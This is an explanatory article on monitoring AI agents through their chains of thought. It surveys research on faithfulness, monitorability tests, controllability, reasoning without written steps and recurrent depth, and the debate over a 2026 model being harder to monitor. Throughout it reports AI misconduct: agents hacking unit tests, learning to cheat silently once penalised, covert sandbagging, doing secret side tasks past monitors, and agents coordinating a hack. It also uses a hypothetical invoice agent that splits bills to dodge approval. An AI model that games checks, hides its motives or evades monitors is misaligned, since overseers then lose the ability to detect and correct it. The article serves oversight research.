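Jia and colleagues checked these measures on two models whose answers had changed after a hint. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-weight version of R1 in 54.3%. The uncertainty and sensitivity measures ranked Qwen3 as more faithful, as expected. The measure that removes the chain ranked the two models in the wrong order, and the one that removes the prompt became unreliable when the model was almost certain of its answer. But with only two models, a random measure would get the order right half the time.

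Even with attention blocked, the hidden states at the chain's positions can pass on information that the written words don't contain, because those states have already drawn on the prompt. Models that compute with rows of dots pass information this way. A chain could therefore score well on completeness in this test even if a reader could learn nothing about the hint from it.

The requirement for completeness is also stricter than a monitor needs. When the invoice agent calls its tool, it may copy the number 2041 straight from the prompt without having written it in its thoughts, and this direct path from prompt to answer is harmless. The agent that splits a bill to avoid the approval limit, however, could meet the requirement by passing every figure through its chain of thought and still never state its purpose.

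The model is still useful as a guide for training. Jia and colleagues changed reinforcement learning so that only the chain's positions contributed directly to weight changes, and left the rewards as they were. In the program-repair task, the language model still cheated, but when it returned a table of expected results, its chain now usually contained the table too. In a second experiment, they trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only afterwards. It followed the hints about as often as a model with standard training, and was equally accurate without them. Its chains continued to reveal the hints' influence, however, while those of the model with standard training did so less and less as training went on.

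## Monitoring agents by reading their reasoning

Suppose the office wants to know whether its invoice agent is splitting bills to avoid needing the manager's approval. The office could have a second language model read the agent's thoughts and tool calls and alert a person when something looks wrong. AI companies already use monitors like this on their own agents.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

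Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify a given property of an agent's behaviour from the material it receives. The property may be misconduct, such as reward hacking, or something harmless, such as using a particular hint. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses that monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent. A more capable monitor can learn more from the same text, and some agents write text that is harder to understand.

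Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give an example of a chain of thought that is not fully faithful but is still easy to monitor. An agent doing long multiplication uses 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. The chain leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that can supply the missing product can follow the rest.

The reverse can happen too. The agent that splits a bill for 1,920 euros to avoid the manager's approval could write any of these thoughts:

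| What the agent writes | Is it faithful? | Can a monitor detect the evasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments over 500 euros need a manager, so I'll pay 480 four times. | Mostly, but it leaves out the division | Yes |
| 1920/4, under lim, ok | Yes | Only if it knows about the limit and can guess what "lim" means |
| The supplier prefers instalments, so I'll pay 480 four times. | No | Not from this text |

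The information is present but hard to read in the middle row and missing in the bottom row. Guan and colleagues treat the first as a failure of legibility and the second as a failure of faithfulness. They consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement for a safety measure and hard or impossible to measure, so they care about it only where it affects monitorability.

### The case for reading chains of thought

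*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, sets out the argument for this kind of monitoring. The argument starts from the fact that reinforcement learning on final answers leaves the chain ungraded, so the chain may contain things the model has learned not to put in its answers, such as an intention to cheat. R1 is a partial exception, because its safety grading covered the chain as well.

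Korbak and colleagues then give two reasons to expect a chain to reveal misconduct. One, the necessity argument, is that many of the most serious kinds of misconduct probably need written steps. For example, an agent trying to copy its own weights to another computer unnoticed would have to plan ahead. They also expect people to understand the written steps, because pretraining on human text leads the model to use words in their ordinary senses.

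The other reason is propensity, the tendency of models to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which means a monitor can also catch misconduct on easy tasks. Korbak and colleagues consider this less robust, because a model might stop writing out its reasoning if it learned that someone was reading it, or if training penalised long chains.

Some premises of the necessity argument are more secure than others. The need for written steps follows from the design of transformers, but new designs might carry out long reasoning in their hidden states. The claim that people can understand the chain is an observation about current models, and more reinforcement learning could make chains drift away from readable English. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning. Some dangerous actions don't, especially once people trust agents with important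 decisions. For example, an agent that controls a company's bank account can do serious damage with a single tool call.

A chain may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, even if the model needs the chain and people can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where monitoring failed although the model needed its chain to reach the answer. It requires monitors to detect only the key factors behind an answer, since no chain can reflect every detail of the computation.

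Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's chain of thought in addition to other safety research, and warn that a harmless-looking chain is not strong evidence that the model is safe. They also say that promising never to train the chain directly could have a drawback, because some such training might make models reason more safely.

### A monitor for reward hacking

*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a monitor that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested while training a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini. The model received a partly finished program and had to make all its tests pass, alternating between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files. GPT-4o, a weaker model, served as the monitor and looked for signs that the agent was subverting the tests.

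The agent often stated its plans openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". In one case, it reasoned that it could add a function that skipped every test, and then added it. During training, it found two tricks that worked in nearly all the programming environments. Cheating rose sharply after it found each trick and fell only after the researchers fixed the bugs that made the trick possible.

The researchers compared two versions of the monitor. One was given only the agent's actions, such as code edits and commands, while the other was also given its reasoning. The second caught far more cheating, including almost everything the first caught. Because both versions had the actions, the comparison measures what reasoning adds, not how well a monitor would do with reasoning alone. OpenAI expects the advantage to grow as agents do more complicated work, since a deliberate bug is hard to find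 in 10,000 lines of new code.

### Penalising bad thoughts

If a monitor can detect plans to cheat, a developer might want to train the model not to make them. Baker and colleagues tested this by lowering the agent's reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. The agent cheated somewhat less than one trained normally and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

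A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and triggering the monitor costs 1 point. On a hard task, an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time:

| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Cheat and write about it | 0 |
| Cheat without writing about it | 1 |

With the penalty, honesty earns more reward than open cheating, but silent cheating earns more than either. If the agent never tries silent cheating, training may push it towards honesty, which could explain why the penalty helped somewhat.

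In one example from the experiment, a test required a counter to be zero. In its chain of thought, the agent discussed at length where the program increased the counter and ended with a vague suggestion to fix the program or adapt the test. It then replaced the check with a command that does nothing, so the test always passed.

A monitor that saw this edit could have recognised the cheating. The researchers showed the monitor only the chain, to isolate the effect of training on it. The experiment therefore shows that a chain can lose its value as evidence while the misconduct continues, but not that the agent could have fooled a monitor that also saw its actions.

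*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the effect in open models, so it is less likely to be specific to OpenAI's training. It is less clear how often the effect occurs. According to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, earlier studies disagreed on whether reinforcement learning harms monitorability.

OpenAI advises developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain, and to be very careful even with light pressure, because they may not notice when a model starts to hide its intentions. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training chains to "look nice".

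### Tests of monitorability

A developer can only avoid damaging monitorability if it can measure it. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments for this purpose. They fall into three kinds:

| Kind of test | Procedure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the prompt and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer | Add a hint to a science question |
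| Process | Give the model a problem with only a few known solutions and ask the monitor which steps it used | A mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem |
| Outcome-property | Measure a property of the result directly and ask the monitor to predict it | Whether the agent cheated on a programming task |

The main score is the product of the true positive rate, which is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate, which is the share of other cases that it leaves alone:

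$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

This is the square of the G-mean that Hase and Potts used. A monitor that correctly classifies 90% of each kind of case scores 0.81, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Intervention tests need an extra step to estimate the share of answers a hint caused, because nobody knows which individual answers those are. Suppose a model answers B in 20% of attempts without a hint and in 80% with one. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 80 B answers, or 75%, but some of the others might have been B anyway. The monitor gets the maximum true-positive score if it flags at least 75% of the B answers, whichever ones it flags.

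The method becomes unreliable when the hint has no real effect. With a limited number of attempts, chance will make the hint seem to work on about half the problems, and the monitor will be penalized for failing to find an influence that doesn't exist. To reduce this error, Guan and colleagues split the 30 attempts with the hint and the 30 without it, using 60% of each set to decide whether the effect is large enough to include the problem and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. Using the same attempts for both would tend to select problems where luck had exaggerated the effect.

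The correction changed one finding. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives wrong answers, monitorability had appeared to fall late in a training run. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, so the score was largely noise. With the new method, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, and the researchers no longer report a score for that period.

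The other kinds of test also have labelling problems. In a process test, the model may find a valid solution that the experts left off their list. Some outcome tests use programming tasks that should be impossible without cheating. If the model finds an honest solution, the test still counts it as a cheat, and a monitor that correctly judges it honest is scored as wrong.

Scores also depend on which cases the researchers keep. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same formula but includes tests where the intervention changes the output in at least 5% of instances. A difference between two published scores may therefore come from case selection rather than the models.

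### Longer reasoning and larger models

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly. In almost every test, a monitor that could read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Results varied by type of behaviour, and monitors did very poorly on Scruples, which tests whether they can recognise reasoning aimed at pleasing the user.

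Longer chains were generally easier to monitor, probably because they contain more of the relevant information. In Anthropic's hint experiment, by contrast, unfaithful chains were longer on average than faithful ones. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic compared chains from different cases, while OpenAI raised the amount of reasoning a model did across whole sets of tests.

Model size had a less direct effect. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it may be able to do more of a task in its hidden states. To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, and compared their monitorability at equal levels of ability.

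A small model that reasoned for a long time could nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A developer who chooses the small model pays more for computation and may give up a little ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The experiment doesn't show exactly how large this tax is, because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them did not fit the trend. The ability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the small models might do worse on unfamiliar work.

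OpenAI also examined two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps, then changed little. Two runs are not much evidence, and they predate the 2026 decline in some newer models.

Developers can also improve the monitor. Larger monitors usually did better, as did reasoning models that used more reasoning effort. The extra effort helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything suspicious, also helped, but less when the monitor saw only the agent's reply. The agents revealed more in their new chains of thought than in their replies to the user.

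### Rare misconduct and false alarms

A monitor can score well on these tests even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, and 100 of them involve misconduct. A monitor that catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones scores 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. It would catch 95 bad runs and wrongly flag about 10,000 of the 999,900 good ones, so a person would have to read an average of 106 flagged runs to find each bad one.

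Reducing the false alarm rate hardly changes the score, but it makes a large difference to the reviewers:

| False alarm rate | g-mean² | False alarms | Share of flagged runs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.941 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.949 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.950 | 100 | 49% |

The score doesn't depend on how common misconduct is. This is an advantage when comparing models, because the number of bad cases researchers put into the test doesn't affect the result. But a company deciding how many reviewers it needs also has to estimate how often its agents misbehave.

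A second monitor could check everything the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, about 90 bad runs and 100 false alarms would still be flagged after its check. But two language models reading the same ambiguous text will often make the same mistake, so the improvement will probably be smaller.

False alarms also matter less when responding to them takes little effort. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the system responds by having the agent try again. The invoice agent could easily redo a flagged decision, whereas calling a manager 10,000 times would be impractical.

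IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. That is less than one alert in 10,000 runs, so a monitor can produce few enough of these alerts for people to review.

No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is for serious misconduct such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own, and found others. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so it doesn't show how many incidents both they and the monitor missed.

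### What actions add to reasoning

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested whether monitors could detect agents doing a secret side task. Each agent had an ordinary main task, such as looking up an election result, and a side task, such as installing software with a known security flaw. METR told the monitor only about the main task, and the monitor estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else. METR set the alarm threshold so that 5% of runs without a side task would trigger it.

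The researchers then counted how often monitors caught agents that had completed the side task. On average, monitors caught GPT-5 52% of the time when they saw only its outputs and 80% of the time when they also saw its reasoning. METR first reported a much larger gain, then corrected the figures in July 2026. Even without the reasoning, the monitors caught about half of the successful runs, because agents often behaved suspiciously. For example, GPT-5 ran one hacking tool twice and then printed part of the results, which made its activity more obvious.

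More capable monitors caught more side tasks, and more capable agents completed more of them undetected. Some failures came from poor judgment, as monitors often noticed an unrelated action but decided it was innocent. In one run, the agent had to write a phrase about a "ladybird dragon slug" into a file. It wrote the phrase twice and checked that it was there, but two GPT-5 monitors that couldn't see its reasoning missed this. In another run, OpenAI's o3-pro presented the same phrase as a possible password for its main task, and every monitor accepted it as harmless.

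These results cover only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and METR had not trained the agents to hide what they were doing. The alarm threshold depended on about six of 120 innocent runs, so chance also affected the catch rates. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce 50,000 false alarms in a million innocent runs.

Arnav, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Red-Handed*, also found that reasoning can expose harmful side tasks that a monitor misses when it reads only the actions. But the two sources of evidence fail in different ways, as the invoice agent illustrates:

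| What happens | Evidence in the reasoning | Evidence in the actions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent splits a bill and explains why | A stated plan to avoid approval | Four payments of 480 euros for one invoice |
| It splits a bill and writes only the arithmetic | Ambiguous figures | The same four payments |
| It considers splitting a bill but asks the manager | A plan that it abandoned | A normal request for approval |
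| It delays one supplier's invoices out of bias and gives other reasons | Plausible excuses | A pattern that shows only across many invoices |

An ordinary program could catch the first two cases by adding up the payments for each invoice, even if the agent had learned to write misleading thoughts. In the third case, a monitor that reads the reasoning would raise a false alarm if the office wanted to know only about actual evasion, though the abandoned plan might still be a useful early warning. Both monitors might miss the last case unless someone compared many decisions.

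Some misconduct leaves little evidence in either an agent's reasoning or its actions. METR's strongest monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, and they mostly failed when the agent did the side task there and only had to write a short answer to a file. If a model could do the same work in its hidden states, showing the monitor its chain of thought wouldn't help. An agent that deliberately does badly on a test might produce only a wrong answer, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

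### What summaries leave out

Most people outside an AI company don't see a model's full chain of thought. For METR's study, OpenAI provided GPT-5's original reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning was summarised. Seeing the summaries raised monitors' average catch rate for Claude only from 72% to 78%, while seeing GPT-5's original reasoning raised it by 28 points. The summaries may have left out useful evidence, but there was also less room for improvement with Claude because monitors already caught it more often from its outputs. METR also warns that the two sets of runs are not directly comparable. A fair test would compare the same monitor's catch rates when given the original chains and when given summaries of them.

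A summary can easily remove what a monitor needs. If the agent wrote that it was splitting a payment to stay under the manager's limit, a summary might read "I worked out a payment schedule", which is accurate but omits the motive. Outsiders who see only the summary also can't cut the original chain short or insert mistakes to see whether the answer changes, and they can't tell whether the original text was clear or nearly unreadable.

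Companies have a reason to keep the full chain of thought private, because showing it to users might create pressure to train it to look respectable, which could teach the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI therefore suggested leaving the original chain unrestricted and having a separate model write a version for users. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on publishing chains, because users who read them could report problems, but their reactions might also create the same pressure.

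Reasoning that a model is asked to write in its visible answer is a poor substitute for its separate thinking text. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* tested models that knew they were being monitored. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in sandbagging covertly 47% of the time when it reasoned in its visible output, but 8% of the time when it reasoned in its thinking text. It was more likely to leave its intention to sandbag out of the visible reasoning.

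Controlled access for outside researchers would avoid some of these problems. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* calls for such access and for companies to publish four indicators: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misconduct, and how much the chain improves detection. The paper's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none published all four.

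Outsiders have had closer access in at least one serious case. In 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that lasted several days. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. They could study how the agents had reasoned and worked together, but only after the attack and with OpenAI's permission.

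## Why newer models are harder to monitor, and what could help

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought (CoT) and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. To find out why monitorability changes, researchers track two abilities that can undermine it. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. No-CoT capability is the difficulty of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

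Suppose again that the invoice agent splits a bill for 1,920 euros to avoid the manager's approval. With enough no-CoT capability, it could work out the four payments without writing anything, leaving the monitor no reasoning to read. The necessity argument then fails at its first step. With enough control over its chain, the agent could write its reasoning but leave out the approval limit. Neither ability makes an agent misbehave, and a model with both may still write down its plans. But a monitor would then be relying on the model's habit of doing so, which Korbak and colleagues considered less dependable than necessity.

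### Low controllability in March 2026

In March 2026, the controllability of models' chains of thought looked reassuringly low. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing test, such as GPQA, with an instruction about the chain of thought, for example to write only in lowercase, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence. The share of chains of thought that met the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across the frontier models.

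The models understood the instruction, and often noted in the chain of thought that they were breaking it, but kept breaking it anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, but control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. The score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model fell by more than 90% during training on mathematics.

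OpenAI concluded that a model that can't change its chain on request probably can't disguise it from a monitor either. But the test could underestimate the control that matters, because hiding a motive may only require leaving out one sentence, while writing in lowercase affects every word. It could also overestimate that control, because a model that follows a user's instruction may never try to disguise its reasoning on its own initiative. OpenAI called the test an early warning and said it didn't know why scores were low or whether they would stay low.

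### Astra's control over its chain

Six months later, the scores had risen sharply. Astra's system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, compares chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Astra controlled 60.9% of its chains, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. The March scores cover chains of all lengths, so the 15.4% is not directly comparable with these figures.

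Length matters because one slip can break an instruction that applies to every sentence. Slips add up like errors in an agent's steps: if they are independent and have probability $s$ per sentence, the model controls a chain of $n$ sentences with probability $(1-s)^n$. A chain of about 1,000 tokens might have 50 sentences. The reported scores would then correspond to these slip rates:

| Model | Chains controlled (%) | Slips per sentence (%) |
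|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 | 1.0 |

By this measure, Astra's improvement over Sol is less abrupt than it looks from the scores, and only somewhat larger than Sol's improvement over GPT-5.5. The formula also shows why long chains still offer some protection. At Astra's slip rate, a model would comply throughout a chain ten times as long only 0.7% of the time. The formula assumes that slips are independent, which they probably aren't, but tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, support the same conclusion. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words.

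Astra's chain can still help a monitor, despite the model's greater control over it. In the system card's tests that didn't encourage Astra to evade monitors, monitorability stayed almost perfect on some tasks and fell on others. Astra also tends to write shorter chains, which give a monitor less evidence even if the model isn't hiding anything. In tests of deliberate evasion, OpenAI and UK AISI found that Astra and other recent models escaped some monitors more often than earlier models did.

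OpenAI has not found evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That inference may be too optimistic, because an agent can write down the steps it needs and still leave out its motive, as in the split bill example.

The decline also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be one. But the monitor could also raise fewer flags for the same behaviour if it finds less incriminating text. For that to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to be about half as likely to catch a given instance of misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol.

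### Hard problems without written steps

UK AISI published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. To estimate no-CoT capability, it had models answer mathematics problems without written working and rated the problems by how long a person would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take longer than about six minutes.

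The 40 minutes is how long the problems would take a person, not how long Astra took, and the figure applies only to mathematics. A student may spend most of that time looking for the right idea, which a model could recognise at once from similar problems in its training text. A long cup puzzle could take a person just as long but offers no such shortcut, so a model might still fail it without writing out its steps. It is therefore unclear how much of an agent's planning Astra could do without writing it down.

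Some of the increase may also be due to the test. UK AISI warned that its earlier estimate, made for Astra's system card, might be inflated because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also had little time for testing. Outsiders can't easily check, since OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

In May, UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode without intervention. By December, its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, so the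 trend is not confined to OpenAI.

### What pretraining and reinforcement learning change

In November, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined which stages of development affect the two abilities, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that no-CoT capability improves with lower perplexity in the base model and with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can increase controllability.

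Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $k$ tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Pretraining aims to lower a model's perplexity. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 50% and 12.5%, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity goes with more unwritten reasoning, probably because people often write a result without the working. To predict the number after "17 × 24 =", a model has to find the product within one forward pass, and the same skill later lets it skip steps in its chain of thought.

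This is bad for monitoring because developers can hardly avoid the cause. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence of the same relationship in other models, including 25 with open weights. It concludes that developers would probably have to give up improvements in perplexity to stop no-CoT capability from growing. Even that might not be enough, since changes in architecture can raise no-CoT capability separately.

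The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March result, where more of it was associated with less control. Tomek Korbak, who worked on both studies while at OpenAI, wrote after Astra's release that its controllability had increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

OLMo-3 was a small model that practised only mathematics, and no reward depended on how it phrased its thoughts. By contrast, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, says that newer models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they grade from the text they leave alone. A model that learns to word its messages carefully may apply the same skill to its chain of thought.

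Chain length could also explain part of the contradiction. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes chains longer, and models have less control over long chains. OLMo-3's score could therefore have fallen even if the model slipped no more often per sentence. Comparing chains of equal length, as Astra's system card does, would show how much of the drop is not due to length. OpenAI's November study says only that reinforcement learning can increase control, so the effect may depend on the tasks, the rewards and the model. The study also calls both abilities "imperfect proxies" for monitorability.

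### Recurrent depth

Unlike an ordinary transformer, Astra uses recurrent depth, also called looping, which is directly relevant to no-CoT capability. The model sends the output of a block of layers back through the same block several times before it writes the next token. The intermediate results stay in the hidden states, so no monitor can read them as text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that such models have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

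A hypothetical model with 96 layers might run a block of 24 of them three times. Each token would then pass through 96 + 2 × 24 = 144 layers, 1.5 times as many as without the repeats, with the same number of weights. The model could do more steps that each depend on the last before it has to write something down. The number of steps would still be limited, but a developer could raise the limit by adding loops.

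OpenAI says it has used the technique sparingly. Pachocki wrote that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That is far from a model that reasons entirely in hidden states, which many critics initially feared. But a twofold increase can still matter. In He and colleagues' small transformers, doubling the number of layers nearly quadrupled the length of the list of rearrangements of five objects that the models could follow. GPT-4 is also an old baseline. The change in depth from Sol to Astra would be more useful for understanding why monitorability fell between them.

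Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and adding more loops until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with technical specifications. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network recalled that investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had relied on the agents' chains of thought. With a heavily looped model, the investigators might have had only the record of its actions.

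### The dispute over Astra's decline

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to Astra's greater capability, not to looping or to rewards for the content of its chain of thought. Pachocki gives three reasons: reasoning is mixed with supervised communication, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them smarter even without written steps. Korbak added that control and capability without a chain of thought had risen together over several generations of models, as one would expect if both came from general ability.

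Critics reply that the drop is too large to be explained by capability alone. draganover fitted a line relating perplexity to no-CoT capability, using only models released before Astra, and found that Astra lay about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. OpenAI had included Astra in its own fit, which pulls the line towards Astra and makes the model look less unusual.

The figure of 6.6 standard deviations depends on how closely the earlier models happened to follow the line. If there were only a few and they lay close to it, even a moderate jump would look extreme. Contaminated test problems could also have raised Astra's score. The refit is good evidence that perplexity alone doesn't explain Astra's no-CoT capability, but it doesn't identify the missing cause.

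Recurrent depth is an obvious candidate explanation for the decline, and OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes increase no-CoT capability. But it is a less natural explanation for Astra's greater control, because extra layers of computation per token don't obviously help a model avoid a word for 1,000 tokens. Changes in reinforcement learning or training data fit that part of the decline better.

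Some critics suspect the pretraining data in particular. The web now contains many discussions of how AI companies read chains of thought, so a model could learn from them that someone will probably read its own. Recent models do seem to consider this. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. These observations don't show that the models got the idea from web pages.

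*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an experiment in which a different model's chain of thought became harder to monitor after fine-tuning on artificial documents. This makes the suspicion more plausible, because it shows that training text can reduce monitorability even when nobody rewards the model for hiding anything. To find out whether this happened with Astra, OpenAI could train smaller models with and without documents about monitoring, and with and without looping.

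Developers' options depend on the cause. If the cause is loops or particular documents, a developer can remove them from the next model. If it is capability itself, monitorability will probably keep falling as models improve, and remedies will have to counteract that decline.

### Keeping training pressure off the chain

The best-supported advice is not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought, because Baker and colleagues showed that penalties can teach a model to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI has committed to avoiding direct pressure on the chains of thought of its frontier models. The advice takes little effort to follow, but it is easy to break by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had unintentionally graded chains of thought while training some of its models, and published an investigation of the consequences.

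Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying those models. The reviewer still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had taught them to leave worrying goals out of their chains of thought. The direct danger from these models might be small, but researchers could have missed an early sign of such goals.

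Other developers do not follow this rule. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes a developer that heavily optimises the chain against a reward model, a second network that scores responses. The model learned to exploit the scoring by writing longer chains, and the developer had to keep readjusting the reward model. A monitor built for OpenAI's models might therefore work much worse on an open model whose chain looks just as clear.

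Even perfect compliance would address only part of the problem. No-CoT capability could still grow with better pretraining, and a model could still carry over what it learns from graded messages to its ungraded thoughts, which is the indirect pressure Pachocki describes.

### Published tests and agreed limits

Regular testing can at least show when monitoring becomes unreliable. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests for other developers, although some depend on private data. In April 2026, it added results from the full set to the existing system cards of four models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. These results give later models a baseline, without which a company could call a new model "fairly monitorable" and nobody would know that the previous model had done better.

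In Europe, reporting does not depend entirely on companies' goodwill, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns it into a filing to the AI Office, which oversees these models (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Pachocki himself co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. draganover wants all leading laboratories to publish, as OpenAI has, how no-CoT capability relates to perplexity in their models.

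Publishing a monitorability score changes little unless a bad score has consequences. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it does not give a number for the limit. Micah Carroll, who leads related safety work at OpenAI, argued that it was in everyone's interest to "agree on shared bounds for monitorability", according to the technology news site The Stack. A shared limit would reduce the competitive pressure to sacrifice monitorability for performance, but it would have to specify the tests, the monitor and the amount of reasoning allowed, since each can change the score.

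### Training for informative chains

Some researchers want to train models to be easier to monitor. Simply asking doesn't seem to be enough, since Astra's system card reports that the model did not become more monitorable when prompted to. Bakker and Anwar add a stage of training that rewards a chain for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the output $Y$ that reading the chain $C$ removes:

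$$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C).$$

If the invoice agent holds half of all invoices, a reader who hasn't seen its chain of thought has 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision. A chain of thought that makes the reader 95% sure removes 0.71 bits of that uncertainty.

The method needs no labelled examples of misconduct and no monitor, so it doesn't reward a model for getting past a particular monitor, although it still puts training pressure on the chain. Bakker and Anwar found that it improved monitorability in three models whose chains had become harder to monitor, one through training that shortened them, one through training against a monitor, and one through the artificial documents. In models whose chains had not been made harder to monitor, the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the chain more relevant to the final answer.

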